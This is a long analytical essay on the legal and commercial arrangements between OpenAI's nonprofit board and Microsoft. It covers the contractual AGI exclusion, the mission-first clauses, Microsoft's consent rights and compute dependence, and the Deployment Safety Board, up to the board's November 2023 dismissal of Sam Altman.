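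OpenAI's systems come closer to the description of AGI in its 2019 announcement. They have reached the level of world experts in parts of mathematics, and their knowledge covers more fields than any one person could master. Whether they have mastered those fields is debatable, but lacking a body counts against them much less under this description than under the contract.

The two chief executives have used very different standards for AGI. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that the world had barely noticed. A few months later, after OpenAI's agreement with Amazon, he told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing", implying that it had not yet arrived. Satya Nadella has dismissed claims of an AGI milestone as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed measuring AGI by 10 percent growth in the world economy. Almost any system would fail that test for years, because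 companies take time to adopt new technology. These remarks had no contractual force, but they suggest how far apart the parties would have been in court.

The profit test concerns OpenAI's *ability* to generate profit, so its losses do not rule out meeting the test. OpenAI was still losing money in late 2026, and when The Information reported the test in December 2024, OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If the test had required $100 billion in booked profit, OpenAI would not have met it until well into the 2030s, but the word "ability" allows a much earlier claim of AGI.

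Suppose, with invented figures, that an OpenAI model brings in $50 billion a year and costs $25 billion a year to run, while OpenAI spends $40 billion a year developing its successor. OpenAI would report an annual loss of $15 billion. It could argue that the model itself makes a profit of $25 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over four years. Microsoft could reply that no model keeps its customers that long without continued improvement, so the $40 billion is a real cost of earning the revenue. Both arguments are reasonable, and the outcome depends on which costs count under the contract.

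OpenAI could also argue from its market value. Reuters put its valuation at $840 billion in early 2026, and investors would not pay that price unless they expected lifetime profits far above $100 billion. But they were paying partly for models OpenAI had yet to build, and the profit test covered only systems it had already developed. In late 2026, then, OpenAI could have made an arguable claim under both tests, but the claim would have been much less useful under the profit test because Microsoft would have had to agree to it.

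The word "ability" helped the mission in one way, by letting the board argue that a system qualified as AGI without selling it first. If the test had required actual profits, a board that held back a dangerous system would have kept it from earning anything, and so kept it inside Microsoft's license.

Other industries have moved away from terms like these. Catastrophe bonds pay investors to take on the risk of a disaster such as a hurricane. Reuters recounts a five-year legal fight over what one of these bonds covered after a 2008 storm, and issuers have since moved toward triggers anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotech companies often tie later payments to whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

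A comparable trigger for AGI would have been harder to write. Insurers know that wind speed is a good proxy for hurricane damage because they have long records of both, but nobody had any record of AGI in 2019. A fixed set of exams would have been easy to check, but a system might have passed them all without being able to do most jobs. The profit test seems to have been an attempt at a concrete trigger, since it contained a number. But it measured commercial promise, which is only loosely related to capability, and it depended on a forecast that the companies could dispute.

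### The "Five Levels" paper

In 2024, OpenAI researchers worked on a paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", that set out stages of progress in AI and could have made the capability test more precise. OpenAI did not publish the paper. Wired reported in June 2025 that it had caused an argument inside the company in late 2024. According to Wired's sources, the paper's specific statements about what future systems would be able to do could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI.

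OpenAI disputed that account, telling Wired that the five levels were an early attempt at terminology and not a scientific research paper. It also denied holding back the ideas to protect its relationship with Microsoft. Companies abandon drafts for many ordinary reasons, and the claim about OpenAI's motive rests on anonymous sources.

Whatever the reason in this case, OpenAI still had a conflict of interest over how precisely to define AGI. If it had published a scale that put its best model at the second of five levels, Microsoft's lawyers could have cited the scale against any declaration of AGI in the next year or two. A vague definition left the board more freedom and made the threat of a declaration harder for Microsoft to dismiss. The public, by contrast, would benefit from a precise scale, because outsiders could use it to judge how close OpenAI was to AGI and whether its board was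 acting in good faith.

### From safeguard to bargaining tool

OpenAI and Microsoft came to need each other's consent. In the fall of 2023, Altman asked Nadella for billions of dollars more. Nadella was willing at first, but Microsoft reconsidered after the nonprofit's board briefly ousted Altman that November, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft and OpenAI's Close Partnership Shows Signs of Fraying*. By 2025, OpenAI had made changing its corporate structure a priority and needed Microsoft's approval to do it, as Axios' *OpenAI's and Microsoft's AI wishlists* (2025) explains. OpenAI, in turn, could threaten Microsoft's access to future models by declaring AGI.

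Microsoft used its power to approve OpenAI's restructuring to press for the removal of the AGI exclusion. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft withheld its consent, and Futurism described access after AGI as a condition Microsoft would not drop. OpenAI refused to give up the clause, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). The companies said in a joint statement that talks were continuing and that they were optimistic about the partnership.

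Microsoft had good commercial reasons for its position. It had committed about $13 billion and built products such as its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models, and it could lose access to the next generation of those models through a board vote in which it had no part. The board would be applying a definition that experts could not agree on, on behalf of an organization that stood to save billions of dollars a year. This risk had seemed remote in 2019, but it looked much closer once Altman reportedly believed that OpenAI was on the verge of being able to declare AGI.

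OpenAI could reply that Microsoft had knowingly accepted these terms, and had received a license, a cloud contract and a share of profits in return. An exclusion that OpenAI dropped as soon as AGI seemed near would have protected nothing, since its only purpose was to apply at that moment. This is the stronger argument on principle, but it would have been more persuasive if OpenAI had taken the definition of AGI equally seriously. In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* recounts. Later that year, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would "define what that means" when the time came.

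The exclusion could protect the mission only if OpenAI's board kept it until AGI arrived and then applied it honestly, but the negotiation also let OpenAI trade it for something else, such as Microsoft's consent to the restructuring. Microsoft would concede more to remove the exclusion if it feared an early declaration of AGI, so OpenAI gained from appearing ready to make one, whether or not its systems met the definition. The nonprofit's board, which had to approve any bargain, was responsible both for the mission and for a company that badly needed the deal. In October 2025 the board accepted a compromise under which OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an expert panel had to verify the declaration.

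## The mission-first clauses and what they let the board refuse

The mission-first clause applied from the first investment onward, while the AGI exclusion would have taken effect only after a declaration of AGI. The clause covered everyday decisions, such as whether to pay investors or release a product, and gave the nonprofit's board a legal defense for choosing the mission over profit. That defense was strong against someone who had only invested in OpenAI but much weaker against Microsoft, which also held a license.

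### The warning to investors

On August 31, 2018, Altman emailed Musk a term sheet, a summary of proposed terms, for the company that became OpenAI LP. The Verge's list of trial exhibits describes a large purple box at the top, where OpenAI warned investors that they could lose their money and suggested that they view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI added that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

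The donation line was advice and gave the board no powers. Four other statements in the term sheet mattered more:

- The duty to the mission "takes precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".
- The partnership might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one.
- It could reinvest all its cash flow in research, development and related expenses without owing the limited partners anything.
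- The fiduciary duties of the nonprofit's directors "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners".

The board could cite the first two statements against an investor who objected to a costly safety decision, the third against one who wanted a payout from a company that was already profitable, and the fourth against one who wanted to sue the directors for neglecting investors.

Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, read the term sheet the day it arrived and called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure." He thought it would be hard to argue that investors weren't focused on their returns. He had a point about the money, since start-ups routinely warn investors that they may lose everything, and the first investors could still make 100 times their stake. But he seems to have underrated the terms about control, because an ordinary start-up doesn't tell its investors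 that it is free never to make a profit.

When OpenAI announced the partnership in March 2019, it said its paperwork for investors and employees began with "big purple boxes". Everyone who signed accepted that the charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026), the ruling that sent Musk's case to trial, quotes a draft of the announcement that Altman sent Musk. The draft went further, with a line that investors "should never expect a profit". The published version also included a less-noticed caveat that OpenAI might update the structure "as the world changes".

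OpenAI kept the warning when it replaced OpenAI LP with OpenAI Global, LLC, the company that took Microsoft's 2023 investment. The notice to investors in OpenAI Global still included the donation line and put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI's employees held their interests through a holding company, Aestas, LLC, whose *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* is dated April 10, 2023. The notice in that agreement puts the mission first, disclaims any obligation to make a profit and allows all cash to be reinvested, but it omits the donation line. That makes some sense, because employees mostly received their interests in return for work, not for money that they could regard as a gift.

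Altman signed the Aestas agreement for the manager, a company that the nonprofit owned, and for the members, under a power of attorney. Employees had therefore accepted the mission's priority in a document that the same person signed for both sides. This is common in employee equity plans, but Microsoft consented in a different way, after long negotiations in which its own lawyers represented it.

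### Which directors could vote

The clause protected the mission only if directors wanted to use it. The 2019 rule on directors' stakes was therefore important, because it kept directors with stakes in a minority and barred them from voting on conflicts with the mission.

On the eight-member board of March 2019, at most three directors could have held stakes. If three did, the other five would have decided any conflict, and a majority of three could have refused a payout to investors even if everyone else on the board wanted to make it.

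The rule covered only stakes in the partnership, so an executive with no equity could vote on a conflict even though his salary and reputation depended on the company and could give him reason to favor growth. Altman told Musk in August 2018 that he planned to take no equity because he liked being "completely unconflicted". He added that he might want some if OpenAI ended up building something valuable that wasn't AGI. Under the 2019 rule, having no equity also let him keep his vote on conflicts.

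It was less clear how the rule about partnership stakes applied to Reid Hoffman, whose foundation had invested while he sat on the board, because OpenAI didn't explain whether a foundation's stake counted as its founder's. The rule also didn't obviously cover businesses that operated alongside the partnership. Silicon UK reported that Helen Toner, who served on the board until November 2023, later said Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture capital fund. OpenAI has called his ownership a temporary arrangement.

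Someone also had to judge which decisions involved a conflict. OpenAI named payouts as one example. It didn't mention product releases, though a profitable release that raised safety concerns would set investors' interests against the mission just as clearly. If the board treated a release as ordinary business, directors with financial stakes could vote on it.

### Why investors could sign away their protection

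An ordinary American corporation could not have made the same arrangement with its shareholders so easily. The best-known example is *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery. Most large American companies, and OpenAI's own entities, are organized under Delaware law.

eBay had bought about 28 percent of craigslist, the classified advertising site, in 2004. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster owned the rest and ran the site largely as a community service, with most advertisements free. After eBay launched a competing site, they issued shares in a way that diluted eBay's holding and adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would make it ruinously expensive for eBay to buy more. They defended the pill as a way to protect craigslist's culture from a future owner who cared only about money. The court struck down both measures. It held that a for-profit corporation with outside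 shareholders was "not an appropriate vehicle for purely philanthropic ends".

The ruling did not require craigslist to start charging for advertisements. Courts rarely second-guess directors who hold down prices or delay a product if they can connect the decision to the company's long-term value. Newmark and Buckmaster lost because they openly defended the poison pill on other grounds. An ordinary company's board could therefore hold back an unsafe AI model by arguing that a disaster would ruin the business. It would have much more trouble if it conceded that releasing the model would be profitable for shareholders and bad for everyone else, which is the case OpenAI's founders worried about most.

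Delaware gives partnerships and limited liability companies (LLCs) more freedom. Its statutes let the owners' agreement expand, restrict or eliminate the fiduciary duties that managers would otherwise owe the owners. The theory is that people who choose these forms can read a contract and decide what protection they want. OpenAI used a limited partnership and later an LLC, so it could ask its investors to agree in writing that the mission came first.

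According to Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee, OpenAI had changed the LLC's duties by contract to match the nonprofit's, so the company had to put the mission first. The nonprofit also owned the entity that managed the LLC, so its board could make the company act on that duty. The nonprofit needed this control because it had little technology of its own to withhold. According to Gonzalez Rogers, it had moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property and all its employees into the for-profit after creating OpenAI LP.

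Delaware doesn't let an agreement remove the *implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing*. This covenant is part of every contract, even if unwritten, and bars each side from acting arbitrarily or dishonestly to deprive the other of what they agreed to. In *Dieckman v. Regency* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court let an investor in an energy partnership sue under the covenant even though the partnership agreement had removed ordinary fiduciary duties. The investor alleged that the general partner had used misleading statements to obtain the approvals that would shield a merger from challenge.

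The covenant would have given OpenAI's investors little help against an honest decision to put safety first. Courts use it to fill gaps in a contract, and OpenAI had explicitly told investors that they might receive nothing. The donation line may have had some legal value here, because it would have made it harder for investors to show that they reasonably expected the board to pursue profit. Investors would have had a better case if directors had used the mission as a pretext, for instance to withhold cash from them and then buy out their interests cheaply.

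It is unclear how completely OpenAI removed its duties to investors. It wrote in the 2018 term sheet that directors owed duties only to the nonprofit, but it left that sentence out of the 2023 notices, which refer readers to a later section of each agreement for details. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI Global's full operating agreement was still not public in May 2025.

### What the board could refuse

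The table covers the period before the October 2025 recapitalization. What the board can refuse today depends on the rules of the public benefit corporation that replaced the LLC.

| The board refuses to... | Main support | Who could object | What still bound OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay distributions | Freedom to reinvest all cash | Investors, if they could show bad faith | Revenue share, cloud bills |
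| Raise more money | No obligation to make a profit | Nobody with a clear legal claim | Its exclusive cloud contract |
| Release a product | Mission ahead of profit | Investors, with a weak case | Microsoft's right to use models it already had |
| Give Microsoft a model before AGI | Little | Microsoft, as a licensee | The license |
| Give Microsoft AGI | The AGI exclusion | Microsoft, in court | The license to earlier models |
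| Carry on, and instead joins a safer rival or closes | The charter and the mission-first clause | Investors with a consent right | The license and the cloud contract |

#### Distributions and fundraising

The board's legal position was strongest when it refused to pay distributions. If OpenAI had earned $5 billion and spent it all on training its next model, investors would have received nothing and had no obvious complaint. But the clause covered only spending on research, development and related expenses. If the company had given the $5 billion to a malaria charity instead, investors could have argued that they never agreed to that use of the money.

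Investors and employees could also sell their interests for cash, but OpenAI controlled employees' sales too. Under the Aestas, LLC agreement, members could transfer their units only with the company's consent. The manager organized or approved the sales, known as tender offers, and decided how many units employees could sell, at what price and to whom.

Employees had a lot to lose by challenging the board's use of the mission-first clause. An employee's interest vested over four years, a quarter after the first year and the rest monthly, and anyone who left lost the unvested part. Departing employees also stood to lose the vested part unless they signed a general release of claims against the company within 60 days. The release did not cover distributions that the company had failed to pay through gross negligence or willful misconduct. OpenAI said in 2024, after the leaked terms caused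 an outcry, that it had never canceled vested units and wouldn't do so.

The freedom to reinvest cash didn't apply to the revenue share, which OpenAI owed under a commercial contract, like its cloud computing bill. The board was therefore best protected when refusing to pay distributions, which OpenAI couldn't have paid anyway because it had no profits.

OpenAI could legally refuse to raise more money, since an existing investor has no general right to make a company sell new interests, but refusing would have been hard in practice. In October 2020, while Microsoft was considering its next investment, Altman texted Musk that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". If the board had turned down Microsoft's money because of the conditions attached, the exclusive cloud contract would have kept OpenAI from going to Amazon or Google for computing on better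 terms.

#### Product releases

The board could cite the mission-first clause to stop OpenAI from releasing a product, and investors who sued over the lost profit would probably have failed. But the clause didn't require anyone to ask the board before releasing one.

OpenAI's founders had considered a stricter rule. In October 2015 Altman proposed a safety board, with himself and Musk as its first members, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he told Musk that the nonprofit's bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Researchers' employment contracts would mention the rule. The mission-first clause required no such consent, so a release could go ahead if the board said nothing.

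Toner said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter, according to Silicon UK. She also said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions". She was explaining her vote to dismiss him, so she had reason to stress his failings. OpenAI had described ChatGPT as a research preview, and its staff may not have thought it needed the board's attention. Even so, it became OpenAI's most important product, and the directors had no chance to consider whether to refuse it.

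The contracts with Microsoft also restricted how the board could release models. OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation, quoted in its motion for summary judgment (OpenAI, 2025), committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". But the 2019 agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive license to commercialize one of OpenAI's models, which prevented OpenAI from open-sourcing that model for a year. If the board had decided during that year that publishing the model would best serve the mission, it would have had to break the contract or get a waiver from Microsoft.

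#### Microsoft's access to new models

The mission-first clause appeared in the agreements with investors, while Microsoft's claim to new models came from a separate contract, the Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement. The companies expanded Microsoft's rights under that contract in 2021 and 2023. The nonprofit had signed the contract alongside the for-profit, so it had made its own promises to Microsoft.

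OpenAI could have argued that the two sets of documents belonged to one deal. Microsoft had accepted the mission's priority when it invested, so it could hardly claim surprise if the board acted on it. The main problem with this argument is that the clause put the mission ahead of any obligation "to generate a profit", which is different from an obligation to deliver a model under a license.

OpenAI had also made it harder to argue that the agreement conflicted with its charitable duties. Each time the companies signed or amended the agreement, OpenAI assured Microsoft that carrying it out would not breach an obligation to any third party. Delaware law generally stops a corporation from escaping a contract by arguing that it had no power to sign it. The board could still have refused to hand over a dangerous model, but OpenAI might then have faced heavy damages or a court order to deliver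 it.

The board could refuse more safely before a model was trained. If it canceled a training run, Microsoft would have no model to claim, and the published terms did not oblige OpenAI to train any particular system. But directors usually learn how dangerous a model is from tests run after training, so by the time they had good evidence for withholding it, Microsoft would already have had a claim to it.

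Once the board had validly declared AGI, it could have relied on the AGI exclusion without showing that the mission outweighed a contract. The mission-first clause would have let the board reject any complaint from the other investors that the nonprofit was keeping an immensely valuable system off the market.

#### Joining a rival or closing

The mission-first clause was broad enough to cover investors' losses from a merger with a safer project, so it would have defeated most claims that the directors had betrayed investors. But investors could still block a merger or a dissolution by using their separate power to withhold consent, however good the directors' reasons were.

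OpenAI could also have kept the charter's promise to help such a project without a merger. The board could have ended OpenAI's training runs and sent its researchers to help the rival while the company continued to exist. That would have avoided some of the decisions that needed consent. But Microsoft would have kept its license to existing models, and an exclusive license could have prevented OpenAI from sharing a model with the rival. Investors could have argued that shutting down the work amounted to a dissolution.

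Under the Aestas, LLC agreement, all unvested interests vested when that company dissolved, so closing would have left both long-serving and recent employees with their full stakes. Those stakes would have had value only if assets remained after OpenAI paid its creditors, and little might have remained if the board had given the technology away.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft did create one body to review models before release, the joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft's (2023) submission to the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit, the companies established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed a threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in another product, and the review included an investigation of what the model could do. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process for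 several advanced models, including GPT-4.

The nonprofit's board could stop a launch by OpenAI but had no direct control over one by Microsoft, which had its own copies of the models. A joint review committee potentially filled this gap by giving OpenAI a say in Microsoft's launches. However, the committee was made up of the two companies, not the nonprofit's board, and the mission-first clause offered no remedy if Microsoft ignored it.

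Microsoft bypassed the safety board at least once. In 2022 it tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had cleared the model. In a 2024 letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of the US Congress, wrote that Microsoft first denied the test and then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to that account, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway.

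Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the episode at the 2026 trial. She said that the model itself had not posed a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* also reports that she accepted under cross-examination that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to build AGI. Her judgment of the risk seems fair. The test is troubling because Microsoft skipped the review when little was at stake and complying would have meant only some delay.

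Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the process can still be true, since the safety board could have reviewed the model after the Indian test and before its wider release. OpenAI also informally warned Microsoft about launching a Bing chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023, and within days users were publishing transcripts of its hostile and erratic replies.

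In both cases OpenAI's staff recommended caution about a product that the nonprofit's board could not veto. A veto over Microsoft's use of a model would have had to be in the license, for example as a condition that Microsoft could not deploy any model until OpenAI had approved its safety. With that condition, Microsoft would have broken the contract by launching early, and OpenAI could have asked a court to stop the launch.

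### Whether the board ever had to refuse

The mission-first clause mostly granted permissions. OpenAI was "free to" reinvest its cash and "under no obligation" to make a profit. A board could have paid generous distributions, released every product and accepted every investment without violating either statement.

The sentence about precedence is harder to classify because it refers to the company's *duty* to the mission. Not For Private Gain reads the agreement as requiring the company to advance the mission above all else. That is a natural reading, but the clause ranked the mission above profit without specifying what the mission required in a given case, which left the directors to decide. Directors who sincerely believed that releasing a model served the mission would have seen no conflict for the ranking to resolve.

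The case that the board sometimes *had* to refuse therefore depends more on charity law than on the investors' contracts. Since April 2020, the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation has defined its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Directors must use a charity's assets and powers for its purpose, and the nonprofit's most important power was its control of the for-profit. If the directors concluded that releasing a system would defeat that purpose, they would have to stop the release even if investors stood to profit from it, and an attorney general could take them to court if they didn't.

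Delaware precedent gives this argument some support. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation, the state's Supreme Court wrote that those who control a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". But the court also judged the foundation's directors by the standards of corporate law, which are more forgiving than the rules for trustees. Under those standards, judges generally defer to directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal interest in the decision.

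The main reply is based on this deference. OpenAI's purpose is so broad that directors could defend almost any ordinary business decision as serving it. Revenue pays for safety research, and wide use of a product can reveal its faults before more powerful versions arrive. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence AGI's effect on society. A refusal could also conflict with the purpose, because the 2020 certificate commits the nonprofit to seek to distribute its technology for the public benefit "when applicable".

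Charity law does not forbid a profitable subsidiary, as Brunson, a commentator on nonprofit law, told Fortune (2026). Taxes were a greater worry, because a US charity can lose its tax exemption if it provides too much benefit to private individuals or companies. Gonzalez Rogers recounts that in February 2022 Altman shared with Microsoft a plan to take the nonprofit out of formal control, partly to reduce "private benefit risk". Giving up control would have lowered that risk, but it would also have ended the board's power to refuse anything.

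The trial did not settle how far the board's duty went. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* notes that the jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission.

The reply about discretion is convincing for close calls, and most decisions about AI products have been close calls. A court would be very unlikely to find that charity law had required the board to block ChatGPT. The argument for a duty is much stronger in an extreme case, such as when a board approves a model to meet a revenue target despite credible evidence that it could cause mass casualties. It is also stronger when directors have not informed themselves, because courts defer to a judgment only if the directors actually made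 one. If Toner's account is accurate, the board made no judgment about ChatGPT.

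## How investors gained leverage over the board

Even a well-informed board that was ready to say no had to consider how investors and employees could respond. By 2023 OpenAI needed Microsoft to approve its largest decisions, fund its research and provide the data centers that ran its products. It also needed its staff, who were free to leave. The mission-first clause gave the directors a defense against investors' lawsuits, but it gave them no way to replace Microsoft's support or the staff if OpenAI lost them.

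### Votes weighted by capital

Under the consent right described in the June 2019 memo that GeekWire reviewed, a Major Decision, such as a merger or a payout, required approval from a majority of the limited partners, with votes weighted by the money each had contributed. Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85 percent of the total, so the company could approve or block any of these decisions without another investor's vote.

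The percentage implies that the other investors had contributed about $176 million in total. Once Microsoft joined, these "mission-aligned" backers had no effective say over a merger or a change of structure. If the contract had capped any one investor's share of the vote, Microsoft would have needed support from some of them to block anything.

Counting votes by capital also favored Microsoft over people who had earned their interests in other ways. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft's stake was significant but short of a majority. Both this and the 85 percent figure can be true, because employees held claims on future profits in return for work and had put in little or no cash.

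Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate-deals executive, acknowledged at the 2026 trial that Microsoft's share of the capital had later reached 98 percent at one point, and that the company held effective approval rights over major transactions (GeekWire). The 98 percent figure probably dates from after the January 2023 investment, since $13 billion would be nearly 99 percent of the total if the other investors had added nothing since 2019. Microsoft already had a majority, so the increase gave it no new legal power, but it made the majority much harder to dilute. OpenAI could have ended that majority in 2019 by raising about $820 million from other investors, but under the same voting rule in 2023 it would have needed nearly $13 billion.

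Microsoft responds that it never ran OpenAI. Wetter testified that it had "zero voting rights" and no role on the board, and Fortune (2025) likewise wrote that investors had no vote on OpenAI's management decisions. It's true that Microsoft couldn't order OpenAI to release a product or hire an executive, and that the consent right only let it refuse. But a right to refuse is very valuable when the other side badly needs a change, as OpenAI did in 2025.

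Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, but Hoffman, who had been a Microsoft director since 2017 according to Ithildin, sat on it from March 2019 until early 2023. He was there as an OpenAI donor and investor, not as Microsoft's delegate, but he owed duties to both organizations while they negotiated with each other.

Wetter added that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. That is weak evidence that Microsoft showed restraint, because a company that needs consent will usually negotiate first and make a formal request only when it expects approval. In 2025 Microsoft reportedly withheld its consent while it bargained over access to AGI, then consented, so Wetter's statement would not count that episode as a rejection.

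Some Microsoft executives saw the relationship as close to ownership. Notes from an October 2020 meeting record a concern about getting "caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" a company that the judge took to be OpenAI, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Musk had tweeted a month earlier that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI, and Nadella said at the meeting that they should think through Musk's perspective. The remark about owning was informal and might have referred to how the relationship looked from outside.

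### The promise to merge with a safer rival

Microsoft's consent right limited OpenAI's promise to help, and if necessary merge with, a safer project that was close to AGI. After Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI could merge with such a project only if Microsoft agreed.

Dario Amodei, then a senior OpenAI researcher, had pushed for this "merge and assist" promise. It was his top safety demand in the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation that drew on his notes. As the deal closed, he found out that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. The notes give only his side, and he is now chief executive of the rival lab Anthropic, but the June 2019 memo supports his account on the main point.

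The public could not learn this at the time because the companies did not disclose the exact terms of the investment. Anyone who read OpenAI's charter and its March announcement would have thought the nonprofit's board could carry out the promise alone.

If Google had come close to AGI first, OpenAI would have had to ask Microsoft to let it join Microsoft's main rival in AI. Microsoft would have had strong reasons to refuse. It had invested in OpenAI partly to catch up with Google. Its directors answer to its shareholders, and they could hardly have justified giving up its investment and its most important AI partner for the sake of OpenAI's charter.

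In Microsoft's defense, investors who put up most of a company's money routinely ask for a veto over mergers, because managers could otherwise sell the company cheaply to a friend. But OpenAI's promise was unusual, and the contract could have exempted mergers that the board approved under the charter. An outside expert could have protected Microsoft from a sham merger by confirming that the rival was closer to AGI.

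### Money in stages

Microsoft invested in installments under three successive agreements, so OpenAI was usually either negotiating the next investment or waiting for part of the last one.

OpenAI was eager in the negotiations for the second investment. In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Some of this was ordinary deal-making courtesy. OpenAI didn't give way on the return cap, which fell from 20x to 6x, but it did expand Microsoft's rights to commercialize OpenAI's technology, and the cap didn't cover those rights.

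The clearest example of investors' money shaping OpenAI's priorities comes from 2022. Mira Murati, then vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal cited most inside the company that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said OpenAI needed that revenue to justify the next investment of as much as $10 billion. Murati testified that Altman gave her the same explanation. In response, OpenAI expanded its sales and marketing team and its business with corporate customers.

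OpenAI seems to have missed the target by a wide margin, since it expected less than $30 million in revenue for the year, according to Kahn's documents. Microsoft still invested the $10 billion after ChatGPT had changed the outlook, so the target was probably never a binding condition. The evidence of Microsoft's involvement is also second-hand. Murati recorded what Altman said Nadella and Scott had told him, and Altman might have exaggerated their demand if he wanted more revenue himself.

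Either way, the target influenced OpenAI without any decision by the nonprofit's board. The investors' contracts stated that the company had no obligation to make a profit, but OpenAI's chief executive was telling employees that future research depended on sales. To protect long-term research from this pressure, the board would have had to find the next $10 billion elsewhere.

Microsoft also influenced smaller decisions, often because Altman asked for its opinion. In mid-January 2023, shortly before the $10 billion investment, Nadella texted to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible, and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied, "Overall getting this in place sooner is best". OpenAI launched the $20-a-month subscription on February 1. Altman was already planning it, so Nadella's text may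 have changed nothing. Still, OpenAI consulted an investor about when to start charging for ChatGPT, while the board had learned of ChatGPT's original release on Twitter.

### Computing from a single supplier

Before 2019, OpenAI could play cloud companies off against each other. It had left Amazon after Altman grew frustrated with the contract terms, and in early 2018 Scott worried that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticize Microsoft on the way out.

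In the 2019 agreement, OpenAI gave Microsoft the exclusive right to supply cloud computing to both the nonprofit and the for-profit. Under the contract, the nonprofit's board apparently could not have run even a separate safety project on another company's cloud.

OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft grew with ChatGPT. In early 2023 Altman told Nadella that the service had reached its capacity of 6 million daily users and turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Only Microsoft could provide more capacity. During the crisis that November, Fortune (2023) wrote that OpenAI relied entirely on Microsoft's data centers to train and run its models, and that it couldn't easily move because of a global shortage of specialized chips.

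Fortune pointed out that Nadella could threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing and withhold its next installment of cash. OpenAI might have had a good claim for breach of contract, but the damage to its business would have come long before a judgment. The published messages contain no such threat, though Microsoft may not have needed to make one, since OpenAI's directors knew that Microsoft ran their servers.

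The license made this dependence more one-sided. Microsoft had copies of the models and could have kept its own products running for some time after a split, but OpenAI couldn't have kept ChatGPT running for a day without Microsoft's servers.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the court that the 2023 agreement also let Microsoft place 20 engineers at OpenAI over the first three years. Nadella acknowledged that one in ten of OpenAI's engineers would then be Microsoft employees, Luciano-Adams reports. Engineers have no vote on corporate decisions, but they would have given Microsoft a much better view of OpenAI's work than the nonprofit's outside directors had.

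### Employees who could leave

OpenAI's most valuable asset besides its models was the knowledge of the people who built them. The board could dismiss those people but couldn't make them stay. California, where OpenAI is based, voids nearly all agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

To keep its employees, OpenAI relied on equity that they could forfeit by leaving. The employees' holding company had a target redemption amount of $150 billion, according to Ithildin, which cites a pretrial filing. That is well above Microsoft's $92 billion and more than half of the $275 billion total for all holders.

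Employees could collect this money only if OpenAI became hugely profitable, so their financial interests on commercial questions were close to investors' interests. Many of them also believed in the mission and trusted Altman to pursue it. A board that dismissed him was therefore likely to face opposition from staff, although the risk of losing equity would normally make people hesitate to leave.

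### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the board's six members, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, dismissed Altman as chief executive. The night before, they had told Murati, by then chief technology officer, that she would take over temporarily. At noon Pacific time on Friday, they told Altman and published a statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board.

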